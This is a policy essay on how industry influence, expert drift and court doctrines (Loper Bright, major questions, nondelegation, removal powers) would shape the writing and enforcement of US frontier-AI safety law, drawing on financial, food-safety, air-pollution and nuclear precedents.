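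Money helps organisations to write sophisticated comments, and richer organisations also tend to be more likely to comment at all. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working draft by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), analysed all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit. Among credit unions, those that commented had, on average, more than three times the assets of those that did not.

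Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by counting the words in ten-word phrases that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Wealthier companies did better, but organisations with more members did not. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule. Campaign donations explained little of the wealthier companies' advantage, while technical and legal skill explained much more.

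The measure may overstate influence. An agency's final document includes its discussion of the comments, so a matching phrase could come from a passage where officials describe an argument and then reject it. Earlier results also conflict. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by their co-author Steven Rashin, which examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organisation's resources and its ability to win changes.

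Companies get another opportunity to shape a rule when the White House reviews it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect for public interest groups.

Most of these findings are averages that include many obscure rules, and the first binding federal rule on dangerous AI would not be obscure. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006) found across 40 rules that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president made no such difference. Industry might therefore get less of what it wants in the first AI rule than in the fourth revision of its testing annex, when most members of Congress have stopped paying attention.

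### The threat of a lawsuit

Companies can also use long technical comments to prepare for a lawsuit. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes well-funded groups sending massive comments that seem designed for "packing the record". A court generally judges a rule on the material the agency had in front of it, so a company that might sue wants every possible objection in the file. Officials must then answer all the significant objections, and a court may strike down the rule over one poor answer.

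The SEC has lost several rules in court, though not always because it answered comments badly. One federal appeals court struck down its rule on shareholder nominations of directors in 2011, and another struck down its rules on share buybacks in 2023 and private fund advisers in 2024. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the SEC now listens more to anyone who can afford to sue. In the paper's data, public companies had more influence than academics even when their letters were similar in length and sophistication. Fear of litigation would explain that, but so would private meetings that the researchers couldn't observe.

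Suing over a rule can save companies money even if they lose, because the lawsuit can delay the cost of complying. If an AI testing rule would cost the industry $500 million and a lawsuit postpones that spending by two years, the delay is worth about $80 million at 8% simple interest, far more than the legal fees. Companies can't count on a delay, because courts don't always suspend a rule while they hear the case.

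Public interest groups use the courts too. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 air pollution rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe environmental groups brought those lawsuits. Courts gave a final judgment on the content of only six of the rules, and environmental groups won at least part of their case on five. Deadline lawsuits are cheap and usually succeed, but they speed up a rule without making it stricter. A group that didn't comment on a proposed rule will also generally struggle to challenge its content later.

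### Jobs, fees and a shared outlook

An agency needs experts, many of whom have worked in the industry or could earn more there. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who promoted biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) while he was head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of biosimilars, within four months of announcing his resignation. The timing looks bad, but biosimilars can save patients money, so the policy may still have been right.

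An official who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on a future employer. The same hope might instead make the official more demanding, since companies want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly and have a reputation for competence. A list of job moves doesn't show which of these happened.

A regulator can come to depend on an industry for money without anyone changing jobs. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, under terms the agency negotiates with the industry every five years. An AI agency funded by fees from half a dozen developers would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any one drug company. Consulting firms raise a similar problem when they advise a regulator and the companies it regulates at the same time.

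The pool of AI specialists is small enough that such moves show up in a single document. The Carnegie report on California's SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues lists 18 writers and advisers. Besides the moves to Anthropic and a California state agency, its notes list one to OpenAI and two to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. These moves aren't evidence of bias, since the notes disclose them and place them after the work on the report, and the new employers have quite different aims. But they do suggest that the same few people will write AI rules, work under them and judge whether they succeed. An agency that barred its staff from working for developers for five years after leaving could lose many of the applicants it most needs.

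Influence can also work through what people take for granted. An article in ProMarket distinguishes buying influence, for instance with job offers, from controlling the information regulators see and from selecting experts whose views already suit the industry. If nearly everyone at a drafting meeting has spent years training large models, they may all sincerely regard a three-month delay as a serious problem and not think to ask whether the public would mind waiting. If the industry did nothing to put them there, the result would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however well it suited developers.

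### When the companies are right

Companies may win changes because they have better arguments. A developer who warns that a test is too noisy to support a ceiling of five points might save the agency from an embarrassing mistake. The AI Now Institute argues that companies can contribute what they know without setting the agenda, and that regulators in many industries treat companies as adversaries. That is sensible advice for running an agency, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular concession was good.

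Most of the research can't settle that either. The table compares each study with what Carpenter and Moss would require.

| Study | Measure of the public interest | Evidence of a shift | Evidence of industry's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | None | Changes between proposal and final rule | Correlation with business comments |
| Wagner and colleagues | The Clean Air Act, for the few rules that courts judged | Changes between proposal and final rule | Correlation with industry comments |
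| Krawiec | None | None | Attempts only |
| Carpenter and colleagues | None | New wording in the final rule | Matching phrases |
| Guseva and colleagues | None | Use of comments in the final rule | Correlation with sophistication |
| Du and colleagues | Returns to shareholders | Changes between proposal and final rule | The SEC's own citations |

Du and colleagues come closest to separating influence from merit. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance from 2007 to 2023, and more than 6,600 letters about them. About 96% of the letters from public companies favoured management, compared with 23% of those from institutional investors. When the SEC explains a change to a rule, it usually cites the letters that discussed it, so the researchers could trace specific changes to individual companies.

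In the three days around the final rule, shares in companies whose letters the SEC cited for a pro-management change fell by 0.7% relative to the market. Shares in companies that had sent similar letters without that success rose by 0.7%. If the SEC had cited the first group's letters simply because they were better informed about what shareholders needed, those companies' shares should have risen.

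The result has limits. The sample is small, at twenty-five rules, a language model classified the letters, and companies that win changes may differ from the others in ways that also affect their share price. A three-day price movement also reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

Using share prices to measure harm wouldn't work for an AI safety rule. The SEC's governance rules protect shareholders, so a fall in the share price roughly measures harm to the people the rules are for. But an AI safety rule protects people who may own no shares in the developer. If the developer's share price rose after it won a higher ceiling, that would show only that the ceiling was worth money to the company.

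A precise statute provides another way to judge a rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base its minimum limits for existing plants on the average performance of the cleanest 12% in an industry, or of the best five if there are fewer than 30. When the EPA set no such limits for some brick kilns, a court could rule that it had broken the law without deciding whether industry's arguments were sound. Congress could similarly require every AI developer to match the average performance of the three best sets of safeguards in use. Anyone could then check a rule against the law, although the required standard might be low if all the developers were doing badly.

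Researchers could also remove the names from the technical comments on an AI rule and ask independent specialists to grade the arguments. If the agency had accepted weak arguments from developers while rejecting strong ones from other people, merit would be a poor explanation for its decisions. It would be hard to find enough specialists with no stake in the rule.

Companies' predictions are easier to check, at least once a rule is in force. In the invented case, developers said a ceiling of five points would block harmless models. The agency could take several models the developers consider harmless and repeat the test with 300 novices in each group. If the results for nearly all of these models were well under five points, officials had set the ceiling at ten because of a mistake. To call the mistake capture, a critic would still need evidence such as an internal email showing that the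 developers knew about the larger test and kept quiet.

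## How expert rule-writers move away from a law's aim

Officials can also change what a law does because they come to believe that applying it literally would do harm, even if no company has misled them. The best-documented American case is the Delaney Clause, one sentence about cancer that Congress added to food law in 1958. Companies played a part, but much of the pressure came from chemists' growing ability to detect tiny amounts of chemicals in food.

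### A ban with no safe dose

James Delaney, a New York Democrat who had led a House inquiry into chemicals in food, was alarmed that the FDA had allowed traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. He told Congress that this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked" (quoted in the federal appeals court ruling *Les v. Reilly*, Ninth Circuit, 1992).

Under the clause, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Officials could judge whether sound tests showed that an additive caused cancer. Once they decided that it did, they had to refuse it at any dose, whatever its benefits. Congress passed an almost identical clause for colour additives in 1960.

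Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the debate over the 1960 clause in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The debate centered on whether anyone could establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. Arthur Flemming, whose department included the FDA, testified that nobody knew how. If scientists found out, he said, the department would return to Congress and ask for the power to set one. Some scientists wanted officials to be able to approve a minute amount that experts considered probably harmless. The House committee refused, saying this would weaken the clause.

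### Better instruments and more carcinogens

*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) describes how more sensitive laboratory tests then undermined the assumptions behind the law. Merrill was the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s and took part in some of the decisions. In 1955, a chemist who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in food would usually report zero. An FDA survey in the early 1980s found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that level. Officials could therefore have far more substances to deal with even if the food was no more contaminated than before.

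Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals. In 1957, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute named four direct food additives and eight food colours as potential causes of cancer. By 1978, researchers had found more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals, and some occurred naturally in ordinary food. One prominent estimate linked nearly a third of cancers to diet but at most 1% to chemical additives, so FDA officials were enforcing an absolute rule against what looked like a small part of the problem.

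FDA officials first found ways around the Delaney clause that its wording could be read to allow. The agency decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "food additives", because they served no purpose in the food. It accepted selenium in animal feed because tumours appeared only at doses high enough to damage the liver. It approved a dye, Green No. 5, that contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, observed that each step made officials more confident in quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how many people a given dose will harm. By 1986 they were ready to go beyond what the wording allowed.

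### One in nineteen billion

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for products applied to the skin, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the worst-case lifetime risk at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA admitted that the clause, read literally, prohibited both dyes, but it claimed an inherent power to disregard trivial risks, generally those below one in a million.

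If all of today's 340 million Americans faced those risks, the orange dye would be expected to cause 0.02 cancers over their lifetimes and the red dye about 38. A substance at the one-in-a-million threshold would cause 340. The threshold applied to each substance separately, so 100 such substances could cause 34,000 cancers while the risk from each still counted as trivial.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial, and compared a one-in-a-million risk to eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxins every 250 days. It still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had told officials to weigh a range of factors for every other hazard, but had written a simple rule for cancer that required a ban after a positive finding. The judges thought Congress could have had sensible reasons for this, such as the public's fear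 of cancer, the low value of dyes, and the agency's ability to ask for a change in the law.

The officials acted less independently than it first appears. The cosmetics industry's trade association had asked for the approvals and defended them in court. Merrill cites a congressional committee's finding that FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to rely on the trivial-risk argument, and he thinks the White House budget office may have been decisive. The scientists produced the risk estimates, but others may have decided to set the law aside.

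The EPA tried something similar with pesticides in 1988. The law let it weigh risks against benefits when it set limits for raw crops, but a residue that became more concentrated during processing counted as a food additive. The EPA had found that four pesticides caused cancer but still allowed them in foods such as raisins and tomato products because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in 1992, ruling that any change was "for Congress to direct".

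Congress made the change in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which passed the House by 417 votes to none. The Act took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. In its report, the committee interpreted this standard as a risk of about one cancer per million lifetimes. The Act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The Delaney Clause still applied to other food additives, colours and animal drugs, as Turner (1998) points out in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, although many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it.

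### Were the experts right?

The best argument for the experts is that the law was supposed to protect people's health, and reading it literally could harm their health. A manufacturer that can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but has a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning someone. The D.C. Circuit gave this example and found no sign that anyone had pointed out the problem to Congress.

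The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) also seems to support the experts. It estimated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides in food under several possible rules.

| Rule | Foods that can trigger a ban | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer risk allowed | Processed foods | 55% |
| Risk up to one in a million allowed | Processed foods | 35% |
| Risk up to one in a million allowed | Raw and processed foods | 98% |

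When both rules apply only to processed food, as in the first two rows, the strict one removes more risk. The EPA's exception was closest to the second row. People who wanted to relax the clause could instead compare the first row with the last, where the more tolerant rule does far better because it covers more food. All the figures are rough, since the committee assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum.

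The objection to the experts' approach is that Congress had heard their proposal in 1960 and rejected it. Flemming had promised to return to Congress for permission, but the agencies later went ahead without it. Merrill thinks the Delaney Clause was unwise and would let the FDA use risk assessment, but he still finds that the agency had read the clause out of the statute. The law's general safety test would already have barred any additive with more than a trivial risk, so if additives with a trivial risk were exempt from the clause, it would never change a decision.

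The experts were probably right about the two dyes but wrong to make a decision that belonged to Congress. Congress was capable of changing the law, although supporters of the experts can point to a case where it didn't. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress rushed to protect saccharin and left the underlying law alone. But it did act four years after the ruling on pesticides, when the food industry needed a new law. Environmental and consumer groups got stricter limits in return, including the extra margin for children. They would have had less to bargain with if the courts had accepted the EPA's exception.

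The clause can still make the FDA ban an additive without evidence that it endangers people. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law". It explained that the dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence doesn't show a danger to people. An agency that disagrees with a rule can also delay applying it. According to Shaheen, the dye had been banned from cosmetics since 1990. The FDA withdrew its approval for food only after campaigners petitioned it in 2022.

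### A duty too strict to use

The EPA did this on a larger scale with toxic air pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the agency to list hazardous air pollutants and set limits for each that left "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

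For some carcinogens, the EPA could not identify any risk-free level. Read literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions of these substances, which would have closed factories and perhaps whole industries. But the duty applied only to listed pollutants, and the EPA decided what to list. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains that this encouraged the agency to be cautious about listing anything. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, blames the way Congress tried to force the agency to act, by combining very strict rules with short deadlines.

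The delay was probably much more harmful than the two dyes. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title III* estimated that toxic air pollution might cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year, though no rule would have prevented them all.

Most legislators in 1970 probably did not want to shut down whole industries, so the EPA had some reason to avoid the literal reading. But it could have adopted a moderate reading and defended it in court. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that "an ample margin of safety" did not mean freedom from all risk and that the EPA could decide which risks were acceptable. The judges treated this phrase differently from the Delaney Clause because Congress had worded the clause more strictly.

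In 1990 Congress took the listing decision away from the EPA by writing 189 pollutants into the statute. It told the agency to regulate the industries that emitted them, mainly according to what pollution controls could achieve, and provided a fallback in case the agency missed its deadlines. The EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 types of source, but it has removed only four substances from the list and added only one, in 2022.

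The superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar has a weakness similar to that of the 1970 law. Once officials find that a system is superintelligent, its developer has to destroy it and may face prosecution. An official who considers that excessive for a useful product can put off the finding, without defying the ban, by continuing to ask for more tests.

### Drift towards strictness

Specialists can make a law stricter too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, but Congress also wanted it to encourage nuclear power. Since 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided what is adequate.

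In its radiation rules, the NRC assumes that no dose is completely safe, much as Flemming did about food. Operators have to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The design targets for a reactor's routine releases limit a nearby resident's dose to 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases. The average American gets about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

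Critics think this goes well beyond adequate protection. Only two of the reactors the government has authorised since 1978 have started commercial operation. Officials will be blamed if a reactor they approved has an accident, but nobody is blamed when a reactor is never built. Coal plants often supplied the electricity instead, and their smoke kills people, so a rule meant to save lives may have caused deaths. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025 and ordered the NRC to reconsider the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe.

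The NRC's defenders reply that "reasonably achievable" already accounts for cost. Since the 1980s the commission has also had to show that most new requirements for existing plants would bring a substantial safety gain worth the expense. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. The two recent reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were about seven years late, and most of the trouble came after the NRC had licensed them. Their designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction.

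In 1974 Congress also abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the NRC only the job of regulating it. That Congress may therefore have wanted some of the extra strictness. The radiation targets are decent evidence of drift from the law's aim, but the shortage of new reactors is much weaker evidence because it has many other causes.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

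An AI agency could drift from the law's aim in either direction, and the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk would give the agency's experts wide discretion. The bill, which is before the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must happen in one of several ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

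Suppose a cost-benefit analyst and a supporter of a ban apply this test to the same model, using the same evaluation results. They agree that the worst realistic outcome is an engineered pandemic that kills a million Americans. Both value a life at $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies have used, so the pandemic would cost $13 trillion. The other figures are invented.

| | Cost-benefit analyst | Supporter of a ban |
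|---|---|---|
| Benefits counted | $20 billion a year, everything users gain | $2 billion a year, the gain over last year's model |
| Chance of the pandemic in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Both of them are being honest. No one has data that can distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for something that has never happened. Even if they agreed on 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would be $6.5 billion, and the model would still pass under the analyst's count of benefits and fail under the other count. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that older models can't provide.

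The supporter of a ban could also point to the risk that the model escapes control and kills everyone. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, this adds an expected annual loss of $44 billion, counting only the deaths of 340 million Americans. That is more than twice the benefits the analyst estimated. The analyst might reply that such a small chance isn't "foreseeable and material" and leave it out. Whoever interprets that phrase would then decide the result, even without any lobbying.

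Approving the model would not necessarily be drift. If Congress passes the bill as written, it will have chosen to weigh benefits against deaths, which the Delaney Clause didn't allow. The test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. Legislators who see the FRONTIER Act as a step towards a ban would be voting for a test that can approve a model with a real chance of killing a million people. It would be expert drift for an official to apply the same test, however carefully, under a law that simply prohibited dangerous models.

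### When the government changes

Sometimes the government changes while the experts' views stay the same. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their largest models. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act of 1950 requiring quarterly reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The companies would have had to describe their security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

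Congress had not changed the statute in the four months between the proposal and the revocation, so this looks like coalitional drift. But the legislators of 1950 had no view on AI, and Trump's supporters could argue that Biden had stretched a law about wartime production. The rule was easy to drop because it was only a proposal. If the department had finished it in time, the new administration would normally have had to repeal it through notice and comment, unless Congress voted to overturn it.

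An agency can also repeal a rule after finishing it. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2026 the EPA repealed its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which it had issued under the Clean Air Act as Congress rewrote it in 1990. Some senators tried to block the repeal, but the Senate voted not to take up their resolution.

In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November 2026 to use hearings and subpoenas to examine the Commerce Department, including its office that tests AI models, which was founded as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. Officials who expect to explain themselves in public may interpret a law more carefully. But a congressional committee can't write a rule or make the department issue one.

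Democrats won at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, by WilmerHale's count. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a new AI law would need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. His Commerce Secretary would choose the first Under Secretary for AI Security. If the FRONTIER Act passed in 2027, that official could count benefits as the analyst does and approve the model in the example. A successor appointed in 2029 could count them the other way and find the same model unacceptable.

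## What the courts allow

The developer in that example would probably sue the official who rejected its model. A federal judge would consider what the statute means, whether Congress clearly gave the official this much power, whether the Constitution lets Congress give it, and whether the official had good reasons for the decision. A safety group could sue over an approval, but it would struggle to get a court to hear the case because it would have to show that a small chance of catastrophe counts as an injury to its members, whereas a developer whose release is blocked can point to the money it loses.

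### Who decides what the words mean

For forty years, judges often had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case in which the EPA had let a factory count all its polluting equipment as one source. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves and reject any other, even a reasonable one. They may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since.

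Suppose Congress banned AI that matches people "across a broad range" of tasks without giving anyone the power to define the phrase. Under *Chevron*, one secretary could have read it narrowly in 2027 and the next broadly in 2029, and the courts might well have accepted both readings. Now a court would settle on one meaning, which would normally last until Congress amended the law. That gives some protection against coalitional drift, but it leaves a judge who has never tested a model to decide whether, for example, thirty kinds of office work count as a broad range.

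Congress can still leave such choices to an agency if it does so openly. The Supreme Court accepted that some statutes expressly let an agency define a term, and that others give it discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides the limits of that authority and checks the agency's reasoning within them. For example, the Court cited a nuclear law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. An AI law could similarly let an agency define "substantial help" with a biological weapon.

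Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, by Hickman and Wildermuth, proposes that judges review rules lightly when Congress granted a specific power, and use their own judgement when an agency relies on a general power to make whatever rules are necessary. Some courts may be more generous to agencies, but a drafter who follows the proposal by specifying the powers a law grants loses little if they are. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) finds that two years after the ruling, no committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it writes delegations.

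### Powers too big to infer

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency had based the plan on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act about the "best system of emission reduction". The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a power of extraordinary breadth and economic or political importance. Judges are most suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

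The doctrine mostly threatens attempts to restrict AI without a new law. A president who used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to halt large training runs would probably lose in court. The quarterly reports the Biden administration proposed under the same Act were a much smaller step.

The president can't easily use emergency powers to get around this. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices ruled that the 1977 statute letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency doesn't authorize tariffs. The government had already collected more than $200 billion. The statute also lets the president "block" or "prohibit" certain foreign transactions, so an order against a foreign AI developer would have a stronger legal basis than a tariff on imported chips. But the threat must come at least substantially from abroad, so the statute is poorly suited to stopping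 an American laboratory.

Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They wrote that it has no exception for emergencies, but without a majority their view doesn't bind other courts. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, and *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the California Law Review, also dwells on the split among the conservative Justices. The doctrine may be less fragile than that, because the three dissenters thought Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs, which doesn't imply that they consider clarity unnecessary, and all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*.

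A new AI law can meet the test by explicitly stating the most drastic power it grants, such as the secretary's power to prohibit the release of a model, so that nobody has to infer it. The doctrine would matter again if a later secretary used a law about testing models to close every large data centre.

### How much Congress may give away

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates rulemaking to an agency must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a statute under this nondelegation doctrine. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* counts two occasions, both in 1935.

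Opponents of broad delegation hoped the Supreme Court would strike down a third delegation in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The commission makes telecommunications companies subsidise services in poor and rural areas, and in early 2022 it charged them 25.2% of the relevant revenue. Congress had set no maximum and told the commission only to raise a "sufficient" amount. Six Justices upheld the scheme because "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, so the commission can't raise far more than the services need. They also refused to require a numerical cap, since Congress could satisfy that rule with a cap too high to have any effect, such as $5 trillion.

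An AI statute therefore needs only a general policy and some boundaries to be constitutional, and it can omit the ten-point ceiling. The Supreme Court has repeated that Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for one that covers a narrow technical point, and power over advanced AI is much closer to the first kind. The word "unsafe" alone would probably still be enough, because the courts have accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". But three Justices dissented in 2025, and two more would make a majority for a stricter rule.

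### Good reasons, and good reasons for repeal

Even within a valid grant of authority, an agency must show reasoned decision-making, which means weighing the factors Congress named, dealing with the important aspects of the problem and giving an explanation that fits the evidence. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration dropped the rule because carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the repeal because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone.

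A new administration would have to meet the same test to raise the ceiling in the invented AI law from ten points to twenty. It would need to explain why the evidence on biological weapons allowed the change, but it wouldn't have to prove that twenty was better than ten.

Courts can also use the test to strike down a new restriction. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to address one concern raised in public comments about what would happen if some states dropped out. An agency would be vulnerable to the same challenge if it kept the ten-point ceiling without answering a researcher's comment that a test with 300 novices in each group would remove most of the noise. Judges are more lenient about predictions at the frontier of science. They would usually let an agency choose between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance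 of a pandemic if it explained its choice.

### Agency heads the president can dismiss

Drafters could once protect a regulator from a hostile president by limiting the grounds for dismissing its leaders. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service didn't fit the administration's priorities. But a 1914 law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

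The ruling directly covers only one commission. But the Court treats issuing binding rules for private companies as executive power, so it would almost certainly strike down removal protection for members of an AI commission too. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that body's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would have no such history to justify an exception.

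Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Anyone drafting an AI law now knows this, which is a reason to decide more in the statute and leave less to the agency. Congress can still require a commission to have a quorum or a supermajority vote before it acts, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but either requirement could leave the agency unable to act.

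### One clause, written two ways

Congress could write the invented AI law in a single breath:

> Nobody may develop or release unsafe advanced AI. The Secretary of Commerce may issue such rules as are necessary to carry out this Act.

The law could instead name who decides, what they decide, by which criteria and by when. The version below takes its deadline and time limit from a template by the Foundation for American Innovation, and the rest is invented.

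> (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall by regulation define "advanced model", using a threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 training operations. The Secretary shall also by regulation limit how much an advanced model may improve novices' scores on a test of skills needed to make a biological weapon.
>
> (b) In setting that limit, the Secretary shall consider the likely number of deaths, the chance of an attack and the accuracy of available tests, and shall not consider developers' costs.
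>
> (c) The Secretary shall prohibit the release of any advanced model that exceeds the limit.
>
> (d) The Secretary shall issue final regulations within 18 months. The power to amend them ends after ten years unless Congress renews it, but regulations already in force continue.

| Challenge | Vague clause | Detailed clause |
|---|---|---|
| The agency misread the statute | Strong. A judge decides what "unsafe" and "advanced" mean. | Limited. A judge checks that the rule stays inside the grant. |
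| Major question | Serious, if the rule stops most frontier development. | Weak, because the text itself orders the ban on release. |
| Nondelegation | Probably fails, but could attract several Justices. | Very likely fails. |
| Poor reasoning | Possible, though the law names no factors to check against. | Possible, and easier to argue, because each factor needs an answer. |
| Failure to act | Weak, because the secretary "may" issue rules. | Strong once 18 months have passed. |

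Under the vague clause, a developer could ask the judge to rule that a model is "unsafe" only if it makes an attack likely. That ruling would strike down the ten-point ceiling. Under the detailed clause, it would not be the judge's role to choose between a ceiling of ten points and one of twelve.

Paragraph (b) settles whether the agency may consider costs, a question that has caused expensive litigation. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not consider costs when it set certain air quality standards. In 2015 it ruled that the agency should have considered them before deciding that regulating power plants was "appropriate". If an AI law doesn't mention costs, litigants will argue over which case it resembles. But under paragraph (b), a developer could challenge a rule because its official explanation mentioned the expense of testing.

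The detailed clause is also less adaptable. It covers only biological weapons, so the secretary couldn't use it against a model that hacks into power stations. Congress could add a paragraph for each danger it can foresee and a general power for the rest, though judges will scrutinize rules made under the general power more closely.

### Prison for breaking a broad ban

The superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and it relies on a definition with many open terms. The Constitution's due process guarantee forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit or that prosecutors can enforce them as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury".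 Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, and they still disagreed after years of trying.

A developer could make a similar complaint about the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks". If a model beats typical adults at 30 of 40 tasks and top specialists at six, two prosecutors acting in good faith could disagree about whether anyone had committed a crime.

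The government could reasonably reply that, as the Court noted in *Johnson*, many criminal laws ask juries to judge how risky a defendant's actual conduct was, and that here the jury would be judging one real model. Requiring proof that the defendant knew what they were building would also help, since an engineer whose emails set out a plan to build superintelligence could hardly claim to be surprised by the charge. The pause on "advanced" AI is easier to defend than the ban because it uses a number.

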